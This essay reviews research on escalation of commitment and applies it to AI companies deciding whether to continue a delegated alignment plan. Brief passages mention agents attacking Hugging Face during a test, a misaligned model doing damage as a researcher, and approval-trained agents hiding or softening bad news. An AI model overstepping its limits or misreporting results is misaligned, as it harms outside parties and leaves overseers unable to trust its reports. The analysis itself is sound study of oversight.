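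Glen Whyte proposed in 1986 that people persist because they take risks to avoid a loss. He drew on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose a manager can accept a loss of $10 million now, or continue with an even chance of recovering everything and an even chance of losing $20 million. The expected loss is the same. In the version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the pain of losing x is proportional to x raised to the power 0.88. Accepting the loss then causes 10^0.88, or about 7.6, units of pain, while the gamble causes an expected 0.5 × 20^0.88, or about 7.0. The manager therefore gambles, even if someone else made the original decision.

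If Whyte's account is right, persistence depends on whether decision-makers feel they are already losing. Davis and Bobko (1986) found that responsibility had no effect when they described the situation in positive terms, which fits this account. But Martens and Orzen found that responsibility mattered as well as losses, so both may contribute.

Prospect theory also bears on how AI companies describe their choices. Executives who think of a pause as giving up their place at the frontier will see it as a certain loss, and will be more willing to take risks to avoid it than if they thought of it as a gain in safety.

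A simpler possibility is that people like to finish things. If so, they should persist more as a project nears completion, whatever it has cost and whoever started it. Arkes and Blumer's scenario can't be used to distinguish this from a sunk cost effect, because the company that has spent 90% of the money has also built 90% of the plane. The wish to finish may have little effect on alignment research for now, because nobody knows how much of the problem remains. It could become stronger if a company believed it needed only one more system to reach a solution.

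Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, attribute the responsibility effect to people's preferences. People who choose a division usually think it is better, but some of the people assigned to inherit a choice would have picked the other division. Suppose that, even after a bad year, people who prefer a division give it 60% of the new money and people who prefer its rival give it 40%. The responsible group, all of whom prefer the division, gives it 60%, while an evenly split inheriting group gives it 50%. The ten-point gap looks like self-justification, but preferences alone produce it.

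This explanation is partly reassuring for a company, since its leaders could be acting on an honest opinion of the plan. But staff who joined because they agreed with the plan would share that opinion even though they didn't choose the plan, so an executive appointed from among them might be no more willing to stop it than the current leaders.

Responsibility may also affect how people interpret evidence. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found that people responsible for a choice evaluated information about it in a biased way, which accounted for part of the effect of responsibility on persistence. They did not search selectively for information that favoured their choice.

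### Do people trust those who persist?

Leaders might also benefit from continuing a plan that loses money if others think better of them for persisting. Frederick Fox and Barry Staw reported in 1979 that administrators became more committed to a policy when their jobs were insecure and the policy met resistance, which suggests that people persist partly to look good to others.

In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested how observers judge leaders who escalate. The study was prompted by executives they taught, who kept defending their own decisions to escalate and argued that abandoning a commitment has drawbacks that economic models leave out. In the first experiment, 429 American adults read a scenario like Arkes and Blumer's, in which a chief executive whose product was 90% developed learned that a competitor had launched a better one. The executive either finished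 the product or cut the company's losses. Participants rated the executive who finished it higher on integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also rated the executive who finished the product as funnier, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a better overall impression.

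In the second experiment, 602 people each received a small sum and could send any part of it to a person who had made one of the two choices. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient would decide how much to return. People sent 60% of their money to someone who had escalated and 47% to someone who had not, which Dorison and colleagues report as a 29% increase.

A third experiment tested whether the trust was deserved. The 1,589 participants included in the analysis made the escalation choice themselves and then decided how much money to return. Those who escalated returned 35% and the others 31%. But people were no more likely to escalate when they knew the other player would see their choice, as they should have been if reputation were a deliberate motive. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have absorbed what others will think and act on it even in private. This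 is possible, but the experiment did not test it. Sleesman and colleagues had also found that public evaluation of a decision made little difference to persistence.

Umphres (2020), one of the three researchers, reported a related pattern in a doctoral dissertation covering 2,754 adults. People rated decision-makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the ratings reversed, so observers were rewarding people for honouring sunk costs.

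This may not carry over to AI. The executive in the scenario risked the company's money on an inferior product, and no one reading about it stood to be harmed. People who could be harmed if an AI company continues might see persistence differently. Investors and employees, who have committed money and careers to the plan, are more like the observers in these experiments, and a chief executive needs their trust every day.

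Dorison and colleagues expected escalation to earn trust partly because it shows consistency between a person's words and actions. If a leader had publicly promised to stop under certain conditions, the wish to appear consistent might instead lead them to stop, provided that the conditions were specific enough for outsiders to see that they had been met. None of these experiments included such a promise.

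### How strong is the effect, and in whom?

The evidence for a general tendency to put more money into failing projects than into successful ones is poor. Staw found it, but Armstrong and colleagues' experiments with students and a 2021 study of Polish adults did not. There is stronger evidence that responsible people persist more than others. The 2012 meta-analysis supports this claim, and newer experiments support it at least partially. But the effect is probably small. Based on the statistics that Białek and colleagues report, any overall effect of responsibility in their experiment was unlikely to exceed about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

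Even an effect of that size could matter for a delegated alignment plan, because such a plan is likely to produce ambiguous evidence, and a small bias changes more decisions when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the evidence is so finely balanced that a neutral judge would continue half of the time. If judgements are normally distributed and responsibility pushes them a quarter of a standard deviation towards continuing, the chance of continuing rises from 50% to about 60%. If the evidence is bad enough that a neutral judge would continue only 5% of the time, the same push raises the chance to about 8%.

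Most of the participants were students or online volunteers who spent about 15 minutes making a choice about an imaginary company. Fox and Staw reported similar results for managers and undergraduates, and Armstrong and colleagues found no meaningful difference between students with and without business experience. This is some reassurance about using students, though the managers were also taking part in a simulation. The replications did not put anyone's career, fortune or life's work at stake. Higher stakes could make people think harder or give them much more to justify.

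The experiments are also short. Staw's students got one report of bad results and made one further decision. In a laboratory study by Bruce McCain (1986), people escalated at first but stopped as bad results kept coming. Garland and Newport drew a similar conclusion in 1991. These findings are encouraging for a company that makes the same kind of decision many times, as long as the bad results are clear. When each disappointing result has a plausible excuse, people may never see the run of clear failures that led McCain's subjects to stop.

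## How do committed people read unclear results, and when is persisting reasonable?

Someone who persists after unclear results may be making a mistake or responding sensibly to a hard choice. In the doctoral dissertation in management *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) argued that research on escalation may never have studied truly failing projects. A result shows that a project is failing only if the decision-maker already has a credible standard to compare the result with. The students Staw studied had no such standard because they could not work out what the next investment would return. According to this account, called decision dilemma theory, people in such experiments face a real dilemma and choose one of several defensible answers.

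Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, apply the argument to Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that Staw and Jerry Ross had presented as a typical case of escalation. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its operating loss exceeded $300 million. William Bennett, the provincial premier who defended the fair throughout, told the researchers that he also wanted it to bring international attention, tourists, trade and lasting infrastructure. Judged by those aims, the fair could have been worth holding at a loss. But Bennett offered this defence afterwards, and an aim such as international attention has no set threshold for failure.

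Bowen also made a stronger claim, in *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, that people can throw good money after bad or decide under uncertainty, but can't do both at once. This is harder to accept, because a project with one chance in ten of returning double its cost has an uncertain outcome, and funding it is still a mistake. Bowen's advice to judge decisions by how people made them, rather than by how they turned out, holds up better. If a company releases a dangerous AI system and then has an uneventful year, it has been lucky, and that doesn't make its decision a good one.

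### Do people stop when the feedback is clear?

Bowen tested the theory on 208 students who made repeated investments. The experiment varied how predictable the feedback was and whether students had criteria for judging it. Students who saw the situation as clear and bad stopped investing, while those who found it unclear invested more. Having criteria also reduced investment when results fell below them.

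Hantula and Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, gave people several chances to spend money on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback and others received ambiguous feedback. Half of each group also had a standard for judging it. In the second phase, everyone received bad news, and only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. Having a standard weakened this effect.

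*When Success Breeds Failure* (Bragger, Hantula and colleagues, 2003) replicated the main finding and added two others. Participants who could buy information about their investment invested less, and the more often they bought it, the sooner they pulled out. Participants who had taken part in a more profitable version six weeks earlier invested more when they later faced failure than the others did, and more than they had invested while they were succeeding. AI companies have had a long run of commercial and technical success, so by this finding they would be slower to accept a failure.

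The experiments support Bowen's claim that unclear feedback causes much of the persistence, though they come from a small group of researchers and involve low stakes. They do not show that the persistence was reasonable. A standard for judging the evidence would probably have made less difference if people had persisted after fully considering that evidence.

Some people also persist when the figures are clear. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards keeping failing new products. Giving them better information did not greatly reduce this bias.

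### Holding on to an early opinion

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, investigated where that bias comes from. They asked 142 people, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, to make decisions about an improved valve for large trucks that would cost $2.5 million to launch. An analyst's report gave a favourable forecast and estimated each factor's importance to the product's success: 70% for market share, 22% for the main competitor's response and 8% for market growth.

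Some participants made the launch decision themselves and then took charge of the product, with a chance of fast promotion. The others gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who made the decision, and they then spent two years on a different project. Everyone wrote down their beliefs about the product at the start, which few earlier experiments had asked people to do.

Two years into the story, a production fault that nobody could correct had left market share far below the forecast, though the market had grown more than expected and the sales and research staff were happy. The analyst's new forecast put the value of continuing well below the guaranteed money from dropping the valve and selling the equipment. In the 1997 study, all 20 academic experts who saw the figures for a similar decision had chosen to stop. Of the 130 participants who had favoured the launch or whose forecasts implied they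 would have, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

Participants who started out more optimistic rated the same market share and growth figures more favourably. When a factor disappointed them, they decided it mattered less to the product's success, although they had learned nothing new about how much each factor mattered. Their original opinion, which had already affected how they rated each factor, then affected their overall verdict a second time. An AI company could do the same after a bad safety test, by deciding that the test was never very informative and by relying on its general confidence in the plan.

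Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people can persist without having been involved in the first decision. Their experiment supports this, since uninvolved participants who had liked the product also continued with it. They also doubt that involvement has any direct effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Involved participants were more likely to continue, with a coefficient of 0.85 in the statistical model before beliefs were taken into account and 0.80 afterwards. The second estimate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), mainly because it was less certain, and an effect of that size would more than double the odds of continuing.

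They also caution that theirs is one laboratory study. One part of it repeated the 1997 study's version of the case, and 60% of the new participants stopped, compared with 66% of the senior managers in 1997. The finding about early beliefs has not been repeated in this way.

### Judging unwelcome evidence more harshly

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment on how people read mixed evidence. They chose 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. For each study, the students first saw a summary of the result, then the methods, criticisms and replies.

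Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to rate the quality of two studies, one supporting each side, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that agreed with them 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the study that agreed with them −0.3 and the other −2.1. The researchers called this biased assimilation. After reading everything, both groups said they had become more convinced of what they already believed, a result known as attitude polarization.

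After seeing only the summary of a study, both groups said their views had shifted toward its result. Their views moved apart once they had read the methods and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss results they disliked. AI safety research usually comes with a long list of limitations, so a committed reader will rarely lack such reasons.

An exact replication of the 1979 study, reported in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found the same lopsided ratings among 118 people recruited online in 2014, who also said that they had moved further apart. But the paper's larger experiment also randomly assigned people to read different mixtures of supporting and opposing studies, a comparison that the 1979 design lacked, and found that people updated towards the evidence whichever side they had started on. Several other teams had measured attitudes before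 and after people saw the evidence, instead of asking them how far they had moved, and none found that the groups polarized. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) describes real polarization as infrequent.

The biased ratings are therefore well established, but the polarization is mostly an artefact of how researchers measured it. This is fairly good news for a company deciding whether to continue, because bad results should still move committed people somewhat towards stopping, even while they complain about the quality of the research.

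The complaints may even be justified. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence, and a simple calculation shows that harsh ratings can be too. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that executions deter murder, and believes that 70% of studies are sound and always right while the rest are no better than a coin toss. A fair reader should then think a study that found no deterrent effect is 68% likely to be flawed, compared with 19% for a study that found one. The reader can reasonably rate the first study poorly, but should still lower their confidence in deterrence from 90% to 61% after reading it.

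In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people ask for. In one experiment, people turned over cards with mostly unflattering information about a student's intelligence. People who liked the student kept looking for something good, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, according to an account quoted by the blog Decision Science News. In two further experiments, participants took a made-up medical test. People with an unfavourable result took longer to accept that the test had finished, were more likely to repeat it, and thought of more reasons why it might be wrong.

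Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a similar pattern in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. These results support Ditto and Lopez's findings, but the experiments used different materials and did not repeat theirs.

Rechecking an unwelcome result is often good practice, but it changes how often a test catches real problems. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If a company repeats the test after every alarm and stops only if the second run also raises one, it will stop for only 64% of dangerous systems and 1% of safe ones, assuming the runs are independent. The company gets fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous systems, and it makes this tradeoff without anyone having to defend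 it. The tradeoff may be good when false alarms do serious harm, but bad when missing a dangerous system could be catastrophic.

### Three worrying findings

Honest, unbiased readers can reach opposite decisions because their statistical judgements differ. Suppose a company puts the chance that its next model is dangerously misaligned at 2%, and has a rule to stop if the chance reaches 10%. Its researchers then report three worrying findings, each twice as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is not.

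To combine them, a reader turns the 2% into odds of 2 to 98 and multiplies by the strength of the evidence:

new odds = (2/98) × combined strength of the findings

The combined strength depends on how the findings relate to each other and how much the reader trusts them.

| How the reader treats the findings | Combined strength | Chance of misalignment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As three independent findings | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 14% | Stop |
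| As one finding reported three times | 2 | 3.9% | Continue |
| As independent, but each marked down to 1.2 | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 | 3.4% | Continue |

The reader in the second row may be a careful statistician, since findings that share a method or an assumption carry less information than the same number of independent findings. The ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model are an example. The reader in the third row may be biased, or may know about real faults in the studies. An outsider who hears only that the company will continue can't tell these readers apart, because their estimates differ by only half a percentage point.

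A much smaller bias than the one in the third row could also change the decision. Marking each finding down from 2 to 1.7 gives 9.1%, just under the limit. Starting from a slightly more favourable 1% would also keep the result under the limit, at 7.5%, even if the reader treated all three findings as independent and at full strength. Nobody can say exactly how strong a piece of alignment research is, so reviewers would have trouble objecting to either adjustment.

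### Looking for uneven treatment

An outsider can learn more by comparing how the company handles good and bad news. Suppose there are three reassuring findings alongside the three worrying ones, each half as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is aligned. If the company treats both sets by the same rule, they cancel and the chance of misalignment stays at 2%. If it counts the reassuring findings separately but treats the worrying ones as a single finding, the chance falls to 0.5%. Each choice can be reasonably defended, but together they make balanced evidence look strongly reassuring.

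This kind of asymmetry would be visible in a company's records. An outsider could check whether the company looked for shared assumptions behind reassuring results as it did behind worrying ones, and how often it repeated tests the model had passed. They could also check whether the company decided how much a test should count before or after seeing the result. Participants in the valve experiment changed how much weight they gave to tests after seeing the results.

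A company can have a legitimate reason to treat worrying and reassuring findings differently. For example, three worrying findings might come from one team using one method, while three reassuring ones come from separate teams. But the company should then be able to point to that difference, and the reassuring findings should sometimes be the correlated ones. If the worrying findings turn out to be the correlated ones at every decision, bias becomes the more likely explanation. An outsider could only see such a pattern with records of several decisions, including the results that the company discounted.

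### The case for carrying on

The first argument for persisting is that earlier evidence still counts. A company may have spent years establishing that a model like its next one has only a 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned. One finding that doubles the odds should raise its estimate to 3.9%, and by its own rule it should still continue. A critic who sees only the bad news and the decision will see this as escalation. *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995) makes a related criticism of experiments that left out what the next investment would cost and return.

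Earlier evidence should count only once, though. Suppose the company started out undecided, and its earlier research lowered the chance of misalignment from 50% to 2%. If it counted that research again when judging the new findings, as the people in the valve experiment did with their first opinions, it would in effect start from 0.04%. All three worrying findings, treated as independent, would then raise the chance only to 0.3%.

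The second argument is that a project can be worth continuing for what it will reveal. Suppose a project would gain $100 million if it works and lose $60 million if it doesn't, with a 30% chance of working. Committing to all of it would lose $12 million on average. But if a $5 million trial would show for certain whether it works, the company could run the trial, continue only if it succeeded, and gain $25 million on average. Running the trial is then the right decision, even though the project will probably fail. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* similarly suggests that a habit of sticking with things may be useful to individuals because it encourages them to learn.

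People also give up on good projects. Heath argued that people set a mental budget for a project and tend to quit when their spending exceeds it, even if the next dollar would more than pay for itself. On this view, they over-invest mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track what they have spent. That would help explain why people who had spent more gave up sooner in the experiment by Negrini and colleagues. A company could make the same mistake with an alignment programme by cutting it off at an arbitrary limit just before it produced something useful.

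However, a delegated alignment plan differs from the cases in which Heath expected people to quit early. Much of the work and computing power also makes AI more capable, so it is hard to tell how much a company has spent on alignment alone. Few of these companies' commitments resemble a budget, and the closest one, OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, ended when OpenAI dissolved the team.

### When the case for carrying on fails

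These arguments all assume that the company can learn more and still stop in time. The $5 million trial is attractive because the company can lose at most $5 million on it. If the trial had a 20% chance of causing a $200 million loss, the expected gain of $25 million would become an expected loss of $15 million.

Testing an AI system can carry that kind of risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a misaligned model working as a researcher could do more damage. If Pachocki is right that understanding generalization will require help from more powerful AI, a company could learn the most important facts about the risk only after taking much of it.

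The argument for learning more therefore supports only some ways of continuing. A company can run more tests on its current model, commission outside research, or have today's agents study the worrying findings, all without training a successor. If it instead trains the successor and watches for trouble, it also learns more, but it loses some of its ability to act on what it learns. Competitors may get ahead while the company studies its current model, which is a real drawback but has nothing to do with how much the company would learn.

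Further testing is also a poor reason to continue if no result could change the decision. The company that treated three findings as one and reached 3.9% proposes to go ahead with training while it runs one more test. The worst possible result would double the odds of misalignment again, raising the estimate to 7.5%. That is still under the 10% limit, so the company would continue whatever the result. To reach the limit, a single result would have to be at least 2.7 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a safe one. Two tests that each doubled the odds would also be enough, but only if the company accepted them as independent, which it declined to do with the first three findings.

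A company can check this before running a test by writing down which results would take it past its limit and how it will combine them with its existing evidence. If it can't name any such results, the test may still be useful research, but it is no reason to postpone a decision to stop.

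## How often do organizations stop projects whose results disappoint?

Drug companies repeatedly have to decide from unclear evidence whether to stop a project, and they leave public records of their decisions. Unlike experiments with students, these records cover managers whose companies and careers depended on the outcome.

A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug normally has to run three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, often on fewer than 30 patients. Phase II also tests whether the drug works, on up to a few hundred. Phase III can involve thousands. In the 1980s and early 1990s, large companies spent an average of about $15 million per drug on phase I, $24 million on phase II and $86 million on phase III. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational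 Scope and Investment*, point out that reasonable people often disagree about what a trial's results mean.

### Firms with one drug and firms with many

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms, which had drugs on the market and others in development, with early-stage firms, which had no drugs on the market and usually only one or two in trials.

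Early-stage firms took 61% of their drugs into phase II within two years, compared with 45% for mature firms. Their drugs then did worse in phase II, where tumours shrank in an average of 6% of patients, compared with 12% for mature firms. Only 14% of their phase II drugs went on to phase III within three years, compared with 35% for mature firms.

Most of the difference came from early-stage firms with more than $30 million in cash:

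| Type of firm | Drugs in phase I | Went on to phase II | Share of those that went on to phase III | Share of all drugs that reached phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 45% | 35% | 16% |
| Early-stage, less cash | 55 | 51% | 25% | 13% |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 76% | 3% | 2% |

The early-stage firms with more cash took 31 drugs into phase II, and one of those drugs reached phase III. Mature firms were also more willing to give up on a drug. By the time of the study, they had dropped, or seemed to have dropped, 43% of their drugs, while early-stage firms had dropped 25%.

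Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple rule. A firm acting in its shareholders' interest should run a phase II trial if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the firm could get by selling the drug now. If X is $200 million, I is $24 million and A is $6 million, the trial is worth running when p is at least 15%. But managers with only one drug may lose their jobs, or the value of their expertise, if they drop it. Adding a private benefit of $10 million to the left side of the rule lowers the bar to 10%. Managers in a mature firm can drop a drug and move on to another, so they gain little from favouring any one of them.

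Cash matters because a firm with enough of it can run the trial without having to persuade investors, who should refuse to pay if the trial isn't worth its cost. Having a partner made little difference. Of the early-stage firms' drugs, 62.5% were in an alliance, typically with a large pharmaceutical company that helped pay for development, and these drugs went on to phase II about as often as the others.

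Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that the private benefit in the rule can also represent honest over-optimism. Their data can't show whether managers were protecting themselves or sincerely overrated their only drug.

### Did the small firms make mistakes?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that early-stage firms were right to accept a lower chance of success because they were pursuing more valuable drugs. Their drugs were about as novel as the mature firms' drugs, and allowing for market size did not change the result. The seven early-stage firms' drugs that reached the market averaged $13 million in first-year sales, compared with $100 million for the 17 mature firms' drugs with available figures, though mature firms probably also had better sales forces.

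Mature firms may run trials better because they have more experience, but inexperience alone doesn't explain why early-stage firms with more cash did worse than those with less.

The last column of the table shows that 8% of early-stage firms' drugs reached phase III, half the mature firms' share. A lower bar for phase II would not by itself produce this gap. If early-stage firms had started with equally good drugs and only set a lower bar, they would have taken forward every drug that a mature firm would have, plus some weaker ones, and at least as large a share should have reached phase III. So their drugs were probably worse from the start, or they ran the trials less well, or they couldn't afford phase III.

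If the drugs were worse and the managers could tell, their decisions look worse too, because they should have dropped more drugs than mature firms did but dropped fewer. If nobody could tell after phase I, many of their decisions may have been reasonable but turned out badly. In Guedj and Scharfstein's data, the phase I tumour results did not significantly predict which drugs firms took forward, which suggests that managers had little evidence to guide them.

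### One drug and one alignment plan

A company that plans to have AI solve alignment resembles a firm developing a single drug in several ways. It makes a series of increasingly expensive decisions based on evidence that people can interpret differently. If it gives up the plan, it has no other plan ready for building more capable systems safely, and what its leaders and researchers have learned becomes less valuable. It can also often pay for the next step without convincing outsiders that the alignment evidence is good enough.

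If one alignment method fails, the company's researchers can try another, as a mature drug firm can switch to another drug. A long record of abandoned methods would therefore show that its researchers respond to evidence, but it wouldn't show that its leaders would ever drop the overall plan and stop building more capable systems.

AI companies also have products and revenue, which early-stage drug firms lack. An AI company that stopped training new models could keep selling its current ones for a while. This should make stopping less frightening, though competitors would soon overtake the company.

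Drug companies and AI companies differ most in what happens after a wrong decision to continue. A drug firm that runs a hopeless phase II trial wastes its shareholders' money and exposes a few hundred patients to a drug that probably won't help them. The next trial usually reveals the mistake, and the FDA can keep the drug off the market. An AI company can use a new model to help develop its successor without passing any comparable test, and most of the risk falls on people outside the company. Because the drug industry has much stronger checks, its record may make AI companies look better than they are.

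### Software projects

Software projects rarely have such formal decision points. To estimate how often organizations persist with bad projects, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information systems auditors, who monitor projects and have less reason than managers to defend them. They sent questionnaires to 2,231 US auditors and received 579 replies. They counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources even though the auditor thought the organization should have stopped or redirected it.

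The 361 most experienced auditors surveyed said that, on average, 38% of their last five projects and 30% of all the projects in their careers had escalated. Escalated projects went on for an average of 21 months past the point when the auditor thought they should have changed course.

These figures are shares of all projects, but the share of troubled projects that organizations continue would be a better measure of their willingness to stop. If half of all projects get into trouble, an escalation rate of 30% to 40% means organizations persist with 60% to 80% of the troubled ones. If 80% get into trouble, they persist with about 38% to 50%. Keil and colleagues did not measure this. They cite a survey of more than 8,000 software projects in which only 16% finished on time and on budget, so some trouble is normal.

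Auditors judged 23% of the escalated projects to have been completed successfully, compared with 84% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because Keil and colleagues asked auditors in the comparison group to describe a completed project that had gone so smoothly they never thought of stopping it. A comparison with troubled projects that organizations did stop would be more useful, but nobody can observe how those would have ended if they had continued. The auditors also knew how each project had turned out when they described it.

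Even so, nearly a quarter of the projects that an experienced observer wanted to stop or redirect succeeded. Some of these may have cost more than they were worth, since escalated projects that went over budget exceeded it by an average of 156%.

The odds of escalation were 21 times as high when a manager argued that the team was too close to the end to quit. The comparison with smooth projects exaggerates this effect, because managers don't need to make that argument when nobody wants to stop the project. Managers can also be wrong about how close the end is. Some software projects are reported as 90% complete for half of their duration.

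Keil and colleagues distinguish two reasons a project may continue despite bad news. In the "deaf effect", decision-makers hear the news but discount it, as people with strong views do with studies that contradict them. In the "mum effect", subordinates hide or soften the news, so even an unbiased decision-maker would continue. The odds of escalation were about seven times as high when managers concealed bad news or put a positive spin on it, though this figure has the same weakness as the one for closeness to completion. AI agents trained on human approval could produce a mum effect without anyone intending it.

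### Investors and bankers

*Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) studied investments that American venture capital firms made between 1989 and 2004. These firms invest in start-ups in rounds. The study found that they became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, although expected returns fell from round to round. Venture capital firms might be expected to stop bad projects more easily, because they have experience and a strong interest in profit, and can refuse to pay for the next round. The later investments were not necessarily mistakes, since an investment can return less than before and still be worth making.

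Guler also studied how the firms made these decisions, and suggests that politics inside the firm and pressure from co-investors and the firm's own backers influence them regardless of the expected return. Partners who share a decision may check each other's biases, but they also have relationships to protect, which can create group pressure. When an AI company gives a go or stop decision to a committee, the decision no longer depends on one person's judgement, but stopping the project may not be any easier.

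In a companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, Guler found that investors differed more in how they handled failing companies than in how they handled successful ones. Investors' experience in the start-up's industry and their proximity to it explained some of the difference, but only for failing companies. Guler interprets this to mean that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress and so take more skill to read. If that is also true of alignment research, decisions about failing projects, which matter most, will also depend most on who makes them.

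Some investors avoid escalation by keeping their bets small. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) describe investors who put a little money into many inexperienced teams and are less likely to fund any given team again. These investors expect most of their bets to fail, so dropping one doesn't contradict anything they have said, as it would for someone with a single large bet.

When a borrower stops paying, a bank can keep treating the loan as good or admit the loss. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, found that banks recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left, as one would expect if the people who had approved the loans were reluctant to admit their mistakes.

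Some explanations for this finding depend less on psychology. New managers have a reason to declare losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors, and may write off loans that would have been repaid. Banks in trouble may also be more likely to replace their managers. Still, the finding suggests that a change of leadership can lead an organization to acknowledge losses it has put off admitting. This is modest evidence for the responsibility effect, which experiments have had much trouble reproducing.

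### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Rates of persistence reveal little about how organizations' reasons for persisting change over the years. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, examined how those reasons changed at the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The plant never went into service.

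Ross and Staw's study of the Shoreham nuclear plant supported a model in which the forces behind a project change as it ages. At first they are mainly economic. When the Long Island Lighting Company planned the plant in the 1960s, demand for electricity was growing quickly, utilities across the country were ordering reactors, and people expected nuclear power to be cheap. The company enlarged its design, went through long public hearings, and did not get permission to build until 1973.

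Psychological and social pressures become stronger once results disappoint. By the late 1970s the plant was years late and costing many times the original estimate, and demand was growing more slowly. By then the company's leaders had defended the project in public for a decade. To cancel it, they would have had to admit that the critics had been right and explain to shareholders and customers what the money had bought. Each year of construction brought the plant closer to completion, so spending the remaining money always looked better than having nothing to show.

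After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, federal regulators required detailed plans for evacuating people near reactors. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in planning. The state's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company finished the plant but could not get a licence to run it at full power, and the argument moved from engineering to politics. Federal officials and the nuclear industry wanted Shoreham to open, partly because a local veto there could threaten other reactors. The company needed it to open because it had spent so much that its survival was in doubt. These reasons had little to do with whether Long Island needed the electricity.

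William Catacosinos became the company's chairman in 1984, cut costs sharply, and continued to pursue the licence for another five years. Unlike a new bank manager who inherits a few bad loans, he could have bankrupted the company by writing off the project he inherited.

A 1989 agreement with New York State ended the project. The company had a reason to negotiate because the state had already created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, that could take it over. Under the agreement, the company gave up the plant, and the state let it recover much of its investment through higher electricity prices. McCaffrey's *The Politics of Nuclear Power* describes how the settlement was revised and how the federal government opposed it. The company received its full-power licence shortly after agreeing to abandon the plant.

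In two decades, bad news about costs had not stopped the project. The company stopped once outsiders could block the project and also offered the company a way to survive. Customers paid for much of that rescue, so the outcome was not a complete success for anyone. An AI company that could not survive without its next model would be in a similar position, and telling its leaders that the evidence was poor might make little difference.

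### Can a project go wrong without a wrong decision?

A project can cost far more than it is worth even if every decision looked right at the time, though in hindsight Shoreham looks like a long series of errors. In 1988, Radzicki and colleagues built a computer model that produced the pattern of escalation without any decision errors.

Suppose a finished plant would be worth $1 billion, and the builder estimates that it will cost $600 million. Building it is sensible. After spending $600 million, the builder finds that it will take another $600 million to finish. The money already spent can't be recovered, so the choice is whether to spend $600 million to get a plant worth $1 billion, which is still sensible. If the same thing happens again, the builder will have spent $1.8 billion on a $1 billion plant while making a good decision every time.

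A builder who has been wrong by half should suspect that the new estimate is wrong too. If the remaining work will really cost $1.2 billion, stopping is the better choice. The builder is therefore blameless only until there is reason to distrust the estimates, which happens soon.

A company that keeps asking for one more generation of systems to solve alignment could make the same mistake. By the third time, it should ask what was wrong with its earlier estimates, which it can check only if it recorded them.

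### Counting the projects nobody writes about

Shoreham became a famous case because it ended badly. Researchers who start from famous failures will find that the organization persisted in nearly all of them, because projects that stop early rarely become famous. Writers also cover projects that persisted through trouble and succeeded, but usually as examples of determination.

Suppose organizations have 1,000 projects in trouble. They stop 400 and continue 600, of which 150 recover and 450 fail. Persistence will look disastrous to someone who studies only the failures and worthwhile to someone who studies only the recoveries. Neither can tell whether organizations continued too many projects, because that depends on how many of the 400 stopped projects would have recovered and on what each success and failure was worth.

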